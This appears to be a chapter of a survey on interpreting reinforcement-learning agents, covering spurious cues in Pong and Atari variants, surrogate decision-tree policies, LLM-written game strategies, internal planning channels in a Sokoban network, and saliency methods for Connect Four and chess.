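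Buzzsaws and enemies appear in many places and combinations, so training can teach a network to recognise them separately. Hilton and colleagues suggest that features generally become interpretable when training is varied enough. They compared networks trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged whether each feature made sense. On average, they judged that about 20% of features did with 100 levels and 84% did with 100,000. These judgments were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven", but it would fit the case of the coin, which was always at the same end of the level even though the layouts varied.

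### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from either the ball or the paddle. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reports that agents in a custom version of the game did better against an opponent that always tracked the ball than against one that moved at random while the ball flew away from it. The paper suggests that the agents used the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was.

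Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this on the Atari version. Across 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. Saliency maps of trained agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, the agents did no better than random play.

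This result alone leaves some doubt, because a screen without an opponent might confuse an agent simply by being unfamiliar. A variant called "lazy enemy" is more convincing because the opponent remains visible. It stands still after returning the ball, until the agent hits the ball back. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the software reads the ball's horizontal speed from the console's memory and keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value while the ball is flying towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball.

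The researchers tested six kinds of agent on this variant and many others. Here are the scores of three of them before and after four of the changes:

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
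| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

In Pong, the DQN and PPO agents went from winning easily to losing badly, and i-DQN's score fell from 19 to −18. IMPALA's score fell only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap. IMPALA has a different network and training algorithm, and either could be the reason. Either way, Pong agents don't necessarily depend on the opponent.

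The other rows need separate explanations. Kangaroo agents earn many of their points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys changes what the agents see and also takes away their target. The agents could still have climbed to the young kangaroo at the top, which is the official aim of the game. In Space Invaders, a shift of three pixels may disrupt a memorised routine.

The researchers also tested people on 15 of the variations (they report 128 participants in one place and 134 in another). People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the games. They always played that version last, so practice probably accounts for part of the improvement. Practice does not explain why the agents got so much worse, but it makes the comparison between people and agents less reliable than it looks.

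### Named objects in place of pixels

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the reliance on the opponent in an agent whose inputs had names. Their agent makes a decision in three stages:

$$\text{frames}\;\rightarrow\;\text{objects}\;\rightarrow\;\text{relations}\;\rightarrow\;\text{action}$$

The first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour. The second uses fixed formulas to calculate values from these properties, such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions based on these values, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree.

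When they followed the tree's branches for one moment in Pong, they found that the agent compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This prompted them to look more closely at how the opponent moves. A saliency map can show that both paddles affect the action, but not that the agent subtracts one height from the other, which the tree shows in a branch.

Named inputs also made the problem easy to fix. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the one that could see the opponent, so an agent can play Pong well using only the ball and its own paddle. The new agent also played well when the opponent was invisible, because hiding the opponent doesn't change any of its inputs.

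As in the scrambled corridor, the relations matter because each branch of a decision tree compares one number with a threshold. If the tree receives the heights of the ball and the paddle separately, it needs many branches to determine which is higher. When Delfosse and colleagues left out the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while neural networks did noticeably worse in only one because they can compute the differences themselves.

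The researchers took most object positions from the console's memory, and also simulated a less reliable detector by removing 5% of the objects and adding errors of about three pixels to the positions. Networks trained on these noisy inputs did about as well as those trained without the added noise in every game except Kangaroo.

An agent that receives named objects as input can still rely on the wrong one. In the 2025 tests, agents with object-based inputs coped well with colour changes, which barely affect their inputs, but most gameplay changes still lowered their performance. The decision-tree agents did best, losing less than 30% of their performance in nine of the 15 games.

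### Surrogate policies

Delfosse and colleagues' tree is a surrogate policy, since it copies a trained network. A common procedure for making one is:

1. Let the original agent play, and record each situation as a list of named objects together with the action the agent chose.
2. Fit a decision tree or a short program that predicts the action from the list.
3. Let the surrogate play. Its mistakes will lead it into situations that the agent rarely reached.
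4. Record what the original agent would do in those situations, add these examples to the data and fit the surrogate again. Repeat as needed.

The last two steps matter because a surrogate trained only on the agent's games never learns how to recover from its own mistakes. The VIPER algorithm, which Delfosse and colleagues used, follows this procedure and gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

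Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, used only the first two steps. Their software finds objects without human help by taking the most common colour as background and grouping neighbouring pixels of the same colour. (This has its quirks. In Breakout the ball and paddle share a colour, so when they touch, the software sees a new object.) A decision tree then predicts the agent's action from the objects' positions, speeds and shapes. In six of their 13 games, the results were:

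| Game | Fidelity | Fidelity with random repeats | Agent's action changed in the test of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 95.7% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Seaquest | 93.2% | 66.2% | 76.8% |
| Breakout | 92.3% | 85.6% | 92.5% |
| Pong | 90.3% | 82.4% | 92.8% |
| Space Invaders | 78.9% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| Boxing | 74.1% | 77.6% | 86.0% |

The second column of figures comes from games in which, a quarter of the time, the console repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. This makes play more varied and harder to copy, and fidelity in Seaquest fell by 27 percentage points.

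A surrogate with 90% fidelity can still differ from the agent at least once in almost every point of Pong. Delfosse and colleagues estimate that a point takes about 60 steps, so if each choice had an independent 10% chance of differing, the surrogate would match the agent throughout only 0.2% of points. Most differences may be harmless, but one as the ball arrives can lose the point. Fidelity, like probe accuracy, should also be compared with a baseline, such as a surrogate that always chooses the agent's most common action.

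The main objection is that even a surrogate that copies the agent very closely may choose the same actions for different reasons. Sieusahai and Guzdial raise this themselves and tried to test it. They used a larger surrogate, made of 100 trees, to identify the most important objects in a situation. They then replaced those objects' properties with values from other situations, choosing the replacement that most changed the surrogate's prediction. If the agent relies on the same objects, its action should change too. The agent's action changed in 72% of cases on average.

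That is some evidence of shared reasons, but it would be stronger if Sieusahai and Guzdial had also reported, as a control, how often the agent's action changed when they altered unimportant objects by a similar amount. In Pong, an agent might change its action after almost any large change to the screen. The replacements may also be invalid inputs.

Coinciding cues make the objection more serious. Because the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height, a tree that tests the ball and a tree that tests the opponent could copy the same agent almost equally well. Tiny differences, such as the flicker in how the game draws the ball, might determine which tree the fitting algorithm produces. Letting the surrogate play and relabelling its games would not help much, because the opponent follows the ball however badly the surrogate plays. The surrogate has to be fitted to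 games in which the two cues separate, such as those with the lazy opponent. Delfosse and colleagues' tree was therefore useful for forming a hypothesis about the pixel-based agents, but the evidence came from the altered games.

### Policies that a language model writes

The objection no longer applies if the readable policy replaces the agent, because the policy's branches are then the actual reasons for its actions. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach from the start. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rules of a game and the code or a description of earlier strategies, and writes a new strategy as a Python program. The method does not train a network to play or copy an existing one.

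The method works in rounds. In each round, the software finds the best mixture σ of the programs written so far, meaning the mixture that is hardest to beat. The language model then tries to write a program π that wins as much as possible against it:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\sigma}\bigl[u(\pi,\pi')\bigr]$$

Here $u(\pi,\pi')$ is the average amount that π wins against π′. The software runs the new program, reports its score, and can prompt the model to improve it before adding it to the collection.

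Hennes and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and 100 hands of Leduc poker, a small poker game with six cards. In rock-paper-scissors, they played it against 43 strategies people had written for competitions. Their best version by overall score won 159.8 points per match on average, and its worst average loss to any one opponent was 37.7. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in the same kind of loop lost 108.9 on average and 423.2 at worst. In poker, the programs also did far better than the networks. They won more on average than a near-optimal fixed strategy because they learned to exploit weak opponents, though they lost slightly when playing against that strategy.

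The best poker program decides whether to raise by estimating two named quantities: the probability $p$ that the opponent will fold, and the average result $r$ if the opponent calls. In simplified form, the value of a raise is

$$p\times\text{pot}+(1-p)\times r$$

A reader can predict from this, without sensitivity scores, how the program will treat different opponents. If an opponent always folds, $p$ approaches 1 and the program's own cards stop mattering, so it bluffs constantly, whereas $p$ approaches 0 against an opponent that always calls, and the program raises only with strong cards. The reader can check these predictions by changing $p$ in the code and running it.

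Some programs are harder to follow. The best rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and weights their votes by the fifth power of their recent success. Each line is readable, but a person would struggle to predict the program's next move without running it. A written program can also rely on a coinciding cue. For example, a Pong program might follow the opponent's paddle, but a reader could find that line and delete it.

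These programs don't help someone understand an existing network, because their code explains only their own behavior. They also need inputs that code can refer to by name. Rock-paper-scissors and poker have such inputs, but Hennes and colleagues regard games with very large observations, such as StarCraft, as an open problem.

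## A Sokoban agent whose plan is held in memory

The cues that misled the CoinRun and Pong agents were on the screen, but an agent with memory can also act on something it worked out earlier, which the screen doesn't show. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Finishing a level earns a reward of 10, placing a box on a target earns 1, and each step carries a small penalty.

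Some versions of the agent receive seven numbers for each square, and others receive a single coloured pixel. In both cases a person can tell whether a square holds a wall, a box, a target or the player, so the encoding is not the obstacle to explaining this agent.

### Extra time with an unchanged frame

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent's network, the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The network learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game's rules or a search procedure. It still solved 99% of test levels of ordinary difficulty, while I2A, an agent designed to simulate future moves, solved 84%.

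The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. In the version that later researchers studied, each of three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. The same-numbered entry across all the squares is called a channel, so each channel is a small map of the board. At every step of the game, the network $f$ updates the memory $m$ three times from the same frame $x_t$:

$$m_t=f\bigl(f\bigl(f(m_{t-1},x_t),x_t\bigr),x_t\bigr)$$

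Each update is called a tick. After the third, a further part of the network turns the memory into a move.

Guez and colleagues tested whether more processing helps by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The frame stayed the same while the memory kept changing, and the agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. An agent with an ordinary memory, not laid out like the board, did not improve.

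In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and looked at individual levels. In one level, the agent normally starts by pushing box C one square to the right. It later traps box B while pushing box A, which makes the level unsolvable. If the agent stands still for six steps at the start, it pushes A first and solves the level.

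The frame before the first push is identical in both cases, so the difference between the two moves comes entirely from the memory. A sensitivity score for the current input changes $x_t$ and holds $m_{t-1}$ fixed, so it misses the memory's effect. The blur maps of Atari agents had the same limitation. An analyst could also follow the gradient back through the earlier frames, but this would still only list the squares that mattered, without showing the route the agent had chosen.

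Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. They counted 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, mostly starting within the first five steps. About 75% of the early cycles disappeared when they made the agent stand still for six steps first. They also trained new agents that could choose to wait, and the smaller the penalty for waiting, the more often these agents waited instead of walking in circles. The agent probably circles to gain processing time, so a map of the board would not explain why it stepped left during a cycle.

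### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the answer in the memory. They trained linear probes to read two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does

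Each probe predicts one of five labels for a square: up, down, left, right or never. The correct label depends on what the agent does in the rest of the level, so the researchers could label squares only after the agent had finished. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Because "never" is correct for most squares, they calculated an F1 score for each label and averaged the five scores.

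The smallest probes had 160 weights and received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a given square. They did far better than probes that received the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped them very little but helped the raw-board probes a lot. The memory therefore stores information about a square's future at that square. A more powerful probe might still work out the same facts from the whole board, as any good Sokoban player can, so the case that the memory holds a plan depends on the researchers' other findings.

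When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from particular boxes to particular targets. Mistakes were common, more so in the agent's own path than in the boxes' routes, but later steps nearly always corrected them. The routes also improved with processing time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' average score over 1,000 games rose over those ticks.

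In levels they designed for the purpose, Bush and colleagues could watch several routes grow at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This route was short but impossible, because the box would have blocked the agent's way through. A few ticks later, a longer route that worked had replaced it. These are selected examples, and the researchers describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

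### Writing a different plan

The stronger evidence comes from activation interventions. A probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each answer $k$. To make the memory at square $(x,y)$ represent that answer, the researchers added the weights to the activations there:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Each set consisted of 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections. The agent normally takes the short route. They wrote "never" on squares along it and a single direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest of the route itself.

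As a control, they added random vectors of similar length. Zhang's test of IRIS lacked this comparison.

| Levels | Layer | Success with the probe's vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long path for the agent | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Long route for a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short path can deter the agent from taking it. Their results varied widely between sets of vectors, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's path. The probe's vectors still did much better in every row except boxes in layer 1, where the gap is smaller.

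Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels that an earlier agent had failed to solve. They trained similar probes on their own network and scaled each change to the activations according to what the activations already contained. Their box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the activations it read altered the box's next move as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if any of the three other directions counted as a success. For the agent probe, the rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

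The low figures for the agent probe seem to conflict with the results of Bush and colleagues, who redirected the agent's path more than 90% of the time. The difference may arise because the agent's own path matters only while it isn't pushing a box. In the levels Bush and colleagues built, the agent first had to walk to the boxes, but on ordinary levels it spends much of its time pushing them.

### Channels that hold a path

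A probe combines all the channels it receives, so it can give weight to some that are merely correlated with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the 2024 network's 96 channels one by one, without probes, and found that many have a simple meaning. For example, a channel for "push down" is strongly active on the squares from which the agent will push a box down.

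They found 20 channels of this kind for boxes and ten for the agent's own steps. Another 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight hold the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square at different times in different directions. A long-term channel then holds the second push until the first is finished, and the information then moves to a short-term channel.

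To test whether the plan is in these channels, the researchers erased their stored values at each step and let the network recompute them from the current frame alone. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most, but not all, of the long-lasting information the agent needs.

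They then changed channels directly and counted how often the agent made the different move they intended:

| What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
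| Box probe from 2024 | 82.5% |
| Agent probe from 2024 | 20.7% |

We learn little about planning from the two highest figures, because they are for channels just before the output. The channels are clearly better than the probe for the agent's path, but for boxes their advantage is under four percentage points and the margins of error overlap.

The labels are also less exact than they appear in the table. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reconstruct each channel from named facts about the board and the agent's future moves. The correlation between the reconstructed and actual values averaged 66.4% for the box channels but only 48.0% for the combined ones, not far above the 40.2% for channels without a label. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because a channel may also hold routes that the agent considers and rejects.

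### How the network builds a route

Because the plan is in identifiable channels, researchers can read the weights connecting those channels as steps of an algorithm. These weights form kernels, which are 3 by 3 tables that determine how much each square's new value in one channel depends on the old values, usually in another channel, at that square and its eight neighbours. The network applies the same kernel at every square.

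Let $r_{x,y}$ and $d_{x,y}$ be the activations for "push right" and "push down" at column $x$ and row $y$, with rows counted downwards. Leaving out the gates that regulate the memory and the other two directions, the update for "push right" looks roughly like this:

$$r_{x,y}\leftarrow F\bigl(\rho\,r_{x,y}+\alpha\,r_{x-1,y}+\beta\,r_{x+1,y}+\tau\,d_{x,y-1}-\omega\,d_{x,y}+e_{x,y}\bigr)$$

$F$ keeps the result within bounds, and the Greek letters are positive weights. Each term has a job:

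1. **Starting.** The term $e$ comes from the frame and is positive near boxes and targets, so short pieces of route appear at both ends.
2. **Extending.** The α term carries a route forwards from a box, and the β term carries it backwards from a target. Suppose an open row has a box in column 1 and a target in column 5. "Push right" starts in columns 1 and 4, and one extension from each end fills columns 2 and 3.
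3. **Turning.** The τ term lets a route that was going down continue to the right. It is weaker than α and β, so routes go straight on where they can.
4. **Stopping and backing up.** At walls and other obstacles the network adds negative values. The extension kernels spread these back along the route just as they spread positive ones, which erases a dead end and lets another route take over.
5. **Settling.** The ω term makes different directions on the same square suppress each other, while ρ helps each to sustain itself. The stronger one wins.

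The winning box route then passes to the agent's own channels, and a few further channels pick out the next move.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps separately. In a level with two equally good routes, one route normally suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When they removed the kernels that connect "push down" and "push right", both routes stayed active. To test backing up, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. Across cases from 512 levels, the same change stopped the network from erasing the route 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They suspect the second figure is lower because negative values also serve other purposes in short-term channels.

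They also found that the agent prefers short routes because a short route normally connects its two ends sooner and then suppresses its rivals. The path channels don't measure length. To separate length from order of connection, the researchers started the memory with a route of 13 squares and one of seven, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. Being shortest and being first to connect nearly always coincide, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun.

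Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted, with low confidence, that the agent compares alternative plans by their value, because they found no place where the network stored such values. Their later results show something similar to such a comparison, since rival routes exist at the same time and their strengths determine which one the agent follows. But the test with the long route shows that these strengths don't measure expected reward.

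### A repair based on the explanation

A correct explanation should predict where the agent fails and how to fix those failures. The agent trained on 10-by-10 boards. Its final stage accepts only that size, so for larger boards the researchers replaced that stage with a small readout that chose the same move as the original 77.9% of the time.

With this readout, the agent solved long zig-zag levels up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on every larger one, however long it stood still first. The path channels suggested why. Each extension weakened the signal slightly, so a long route faded before its two ends met. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the memory by 1.2, without any retraining, and the agent solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. A level with a dead end, which it had solved at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30, became solvable at 40 by 40. (The main text gives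 the factor for the largest board as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

Few explanations of trained agents have led to a repair this simple. However, the repair supports the diagnosis of a fading signal more than it supports the precise account of the kernels, because the researchers scaled a broad group of weights. When they scaled only the path channels' kernels, the repair worked less well.

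Parts of the agent's behaviour remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back, and the algorithm above doesn't determine when it switches. Moving the agent by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

### Repeating the analysis with AI agents

The results have held up in several networks. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRCs from different random starting points and found path channels in all of them with an automatic method. Each network also had similar extension kernels, and in most of them rival directions suppressed each other in the same way. The work by Bush and colleagues is partly independent confirmation because it used a different network and encoding, but the two teams share a member and used closely related probes.

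*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) tested whether AI agents would arrive at the findings of Bush and colleagues on their own. Du and Chung gave the agents the game, a trained Sokoban network and the question of whether such networks form internal plans and how those plans guide behaviour. They withheld the paper by Bush and colleagues and switched off web access. Beforehand, they had divided the paper's main findings into 11 parts: four about probes, four about how plans develop and three about interventions. A language model judged how many of these parts appeared, with evidence, in the agents' final reports, and a blinded expert largely agreed with its judgments.

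The Station system lets six agents choose their own lines of research and read each other's papers. A supervising agent discourages them from changing direction too soon, and they periodically review their own work.

| System | Share of the 11 findings recovered |
|---|---|
| Station | 75.8% |
| Station without supervision and self-review | 57.9% |
| AI Scientist-v2, with three different language models | 6.1–19.2% |
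| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1% |

Station did better on the findings about probes than on the other two groups. It never found that plans grow from both ends. The other systems often chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start, which made their later work worse.

This is encouraging but limited evidence of reproducibility. The agents studied a network they were given, so their success shows that the analysis can be repeated but not that other networks work the same way. The experiment did not cover path channels or kernels. The question also suggested looking for internal plans, and the language models date from 2026, so their training data may well have included the 2025 paper. But remembering the paper can't have been enough, because the weaker systems used the same kinds of model and recovered very little. Chung is an author of both papers.

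Most systems failed because they chose poorly what to look for, even though they could inspect the whole network. The human researchers chose well because they reasoned from the game. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on its neighbours, so a plan could conveniently be stored square by square.

### A memory shaped like the board

That reasoning might not carry over to other agents. The DRC's memory keeps the board's layout because the network processes every square in the same way and, apart from a few board-wide summaries, passes information only between neighbours. Researchers therefore know in advance which numbers belong to which square. The gates also act on each channel separately, which probably encourages single channels to develop their own meanings. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the memory in 2024, the autoencoder features matched the agent's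 moves less well than single channels did, by an average of 5.9 F1 points.

If the network instead mixed the numbers for all the squares together, as the scrambled corridor mixes its bits, a probe of one square's numbers would detect nothing, and no channel could be read as a map.

A network can plan without this kind of memory. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which keeps nothing from one step to the next, and a probe could read future box moves from its activations with an F1 of 84.5%. The ResNet works out its plan again from each frame, so a sensitivity score would cover everything that causes a move, even if it didn't reveal the planned route. But the ResNet also processes the board as a grid. Outside Sokoban, Bush and colleagues offer only preliminary results from a simplified Pac-Man, and there is evidence of look-ahead in a chess network, but both games are also played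 on grids.

Guez and colleagues trained an agent with an ordinary memory on the same puzzles, and no part of that memory was designed to correspond to a square. This agent would be a natural next case, but it solved only 74% of the levels and a similar one gained nothing from extra time, so it may have no plan to find. A fairer test would need an agent that plays as well as the DRC and improves with extra time, but has no map of the board built into its memory.

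## Board-game networks: Connect Four and chess

Like the Sokoban agent, many chess networks keep a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, and at least some compute future moves internally. But unlike Sokoban's input, theirs can contain the same fact about a position dozens of times, which complicates any method that changes one entry at a time.

### A board as a stack of planes

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe its input as a stack of planes, each an 8 by 8 grid of numbers. Twelve planes record the pieces, one for each of the six kinds on each side. The plane for the player's own knights, for example, has a 1 wherever such a knight stands and a 0 everywhere else. Two more planes record whether the position has occurred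 before. The network receives these 14 planes for the current position and for each of the seven before it. Seven further planes give the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters, so a chess position takes

$$8\times 14+7=119$$

planes, or 7,616 numbers.

Most of these numbers have a plain meaning, such as "my knight is on f3" (the letter gives the column and the number the row), so the encoding isn't opaque in the way a learned code is. It is still difficult to analyze because it contains hidden redundancy. A knight that has stood on f3 throughout the last eight positions puts a 1 in eight planes. If an analyst erases only the current one, seven copies remain, and the input describes a game in which a knight vanished. Erasing all eight may leave some of the recent moves making no sense. The right to castle on one side is also stored redundantly, as a single yes or no that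 fills a whole plane with 64 identical numbers.

McGrath and colleagues report that the past positions improve AlphaZero's play only marginally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of these positions on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They replaced the history with zeros, with copies of the current position or with an invented but valid history. Leela's output usually changed little, but in some positions it changed a lot, and the researchers could not work out why. They therefore trained the network further until it behaved the same with and without a history, then left the history out. The adjusted network was as strong as the original, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) also uses it.

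### Hiding colours in Connect Four

Erasing a piece from an input plane marks the square as empty, not as unknown. In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) avoided this problem by training an agent for which "unknown" is a normal input.

In Connect Four, two players drop coloured pieces into a grid of six rows and seven columns, and the first to line up four wins. The network receives one plane for each player's pieces and one for the empty squares. To hide a piece's colour, the researchers set its entries in both colour planes to zero. The third plane still shows that the square is occupied, so the agent can always find a legal move.

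The agent learned with the PPO algorithm by playing against itself while the software hid the colours of a random share of the pieces, up to half. Hiding the colours weakened its play somewhat. With all colours visible, it won 66% of games against a search program that simulated 1,000 games, compared with 93.6% for an agent that had always seen every colour.

In the test, a saliency method receives the full board and scores each piece by its influence on the agent's preferred move. The agent then sees the colours of the higher-scoring half of the pieces and chooses its move from those. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games against each other this way. A method that finds the useful pieces should win more often.

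| Method | How it scores a piece | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShap | approximates Shapley values by passing scores back through the network | joint first |
| Guided backpropagation | passes the gradient back but discards negative parts | joint first |
| Frank–Wolfe | searches for a small set of colours that preserves the agent's preference | joint first |
| Gradient | measures the effect of a tiny change | middle group |
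| Layer-wise relevance propagation | divides the output among the units of each layer | middle group |
| Deep Taylor | divides the output by a related rule | middle group |
| SmoothGrad | averages gradients over noisy copies of the input | last |

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad did worst because its noisy copies are not valid boards.

Another test used 500 positions in which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The correct explanation was known, because the pieces that mattered were the three that the move would complete into a line of four. DeepShap and guided backpropagation did well again. Frank–Wolfe had come joint first in the tournament, but here it generally did worse than Shapley values estimated by sampling. It often picked pieces that led the agent to the right move for a different reason. Success in the tournament therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful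 explanation, since a set of inputs can be sufficient for a decision without being the basis for it.

Plain gradients found the winning pieces more often than sampled Shapley values did, although Shapley values have the best theoretical justification and the researchers used about 26,500 samples to estimate each one. Shapley values require a sensible output for every set of known colours. Training on partial information makes these inputs valid but does not ensure that the agent responds to them meaningfully. When most colours were hidden, the output of an agent trained with up to all of them hidden was often close to random. Averaging only over sets with at least half the colours known gave better results.

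### Removing chess pieces

In chess, a player has to know what a piece is to know how it may move, so hiding colours would not work. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) instead remove pieces one at a time. The maps that Greydanus and colleagues introduced add up the changes for all actions. The 2019 method, SARFA, corrects this weakness by giving a piece a high score only if removing it makes the chosen move less attractive relative to the other moves and has little effect on how those moves compare with one another.

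Let $P(s,\hat a)$ be the share that the chosen move $\hat a$ gets when a softmax turns the values of all moves in position $s$ into probabilities, and let $s'$ be the position without the piece. The first quantity is the fall in that share:

$$\Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

The second uses the KL divergence $D$ between the probabilities of the remaining moves before and after the removal. The score $S$ is the harmonic mean of the two:

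$$K=\frac{1}{1+D},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Suppose removing a bishop lowers the chosen move's share from 0.6 to 0.1, so $\Delta p$ is 0.5. If the other moves keep their relative shares, $K$ is 1 and the score is 0.67. If the removal changes those relative shares so that $D$ is 3, $K$ falls to 0.25 and the score to 0.33. If removing a queen lowers the value of every move by about the same amount, the queen scores close to zero.

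Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 fairly strong club players. Each puzzle came with no map or with one of three kinds:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Change in the chosen move's value | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

(The text of the paper describes the last method as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures.)

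The two older kinds of map apparently did more harm than good. SARFA's maps helped, but as hints about the solution. They mainly explained the moves of Stockfish 10, a chess engine that combines search with a heuristic evaluation of each position and is not a trained agent. Each puzzle also has a single correct move, and any player who finds it for sound reasons will depend on much the same pieces. A comparison with three experts, who marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, has the same limitation. SARFA separated the marked pieces from the others with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The maps therefore identify what matters in a position, but not how the engine chose its move.

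In one of the puzzles, SARFA highlights White's queen, a rook and a bishop, but the map leaves out the tactic that uses them. White's queen captures a pawn on h7, Black's king has to capture the queen, and the rook then moves to h5 and gives checkmate. The king can't escape to g6 because the bishop guards that square.

The map highlights the three pieces but doesn't show the order of the moves, the forced capture or the roles of h5 and g6. SARFA can't highlight an empty square, because it works by removing pieces. The same highlights would fit a plan in which the bishop protects the queen and the rook only guards an escape square. One could test the explanation by moving the bishop to a square from which it no longer guards g6, or by adding a black piece that can capture on h5. A player that relies on the tactic should then reject the sacrifice. But readers can think of these tests only after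 working out the tactic themselves.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

A tactic depends on relations between pieces, and a network may compute such relations in its activations. McGrath and colleagues looked for them in AlphaZero. Its network starts with random weights and plays against itself using a tree search that concentrates on promising continuations. The network learns to predict the moves the search selects and the result of the game. It never trains on human games, so any human concepts in it did not come from imitating people.

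The researchers treated a concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. Some concepts were simple, such as whether the player has both bishops. Others came from the evaluation rules of an older version of Stockfish, including how freely the pieces can move and how safe the king is. For each concept, they trained linear probes on at least 50,000 positions from human games. They penalised large weights because each layer has 16,384 activations. As controls, they also trained probes on the input planes instead of the activations, and probes to predict random numbers instead of the concept.

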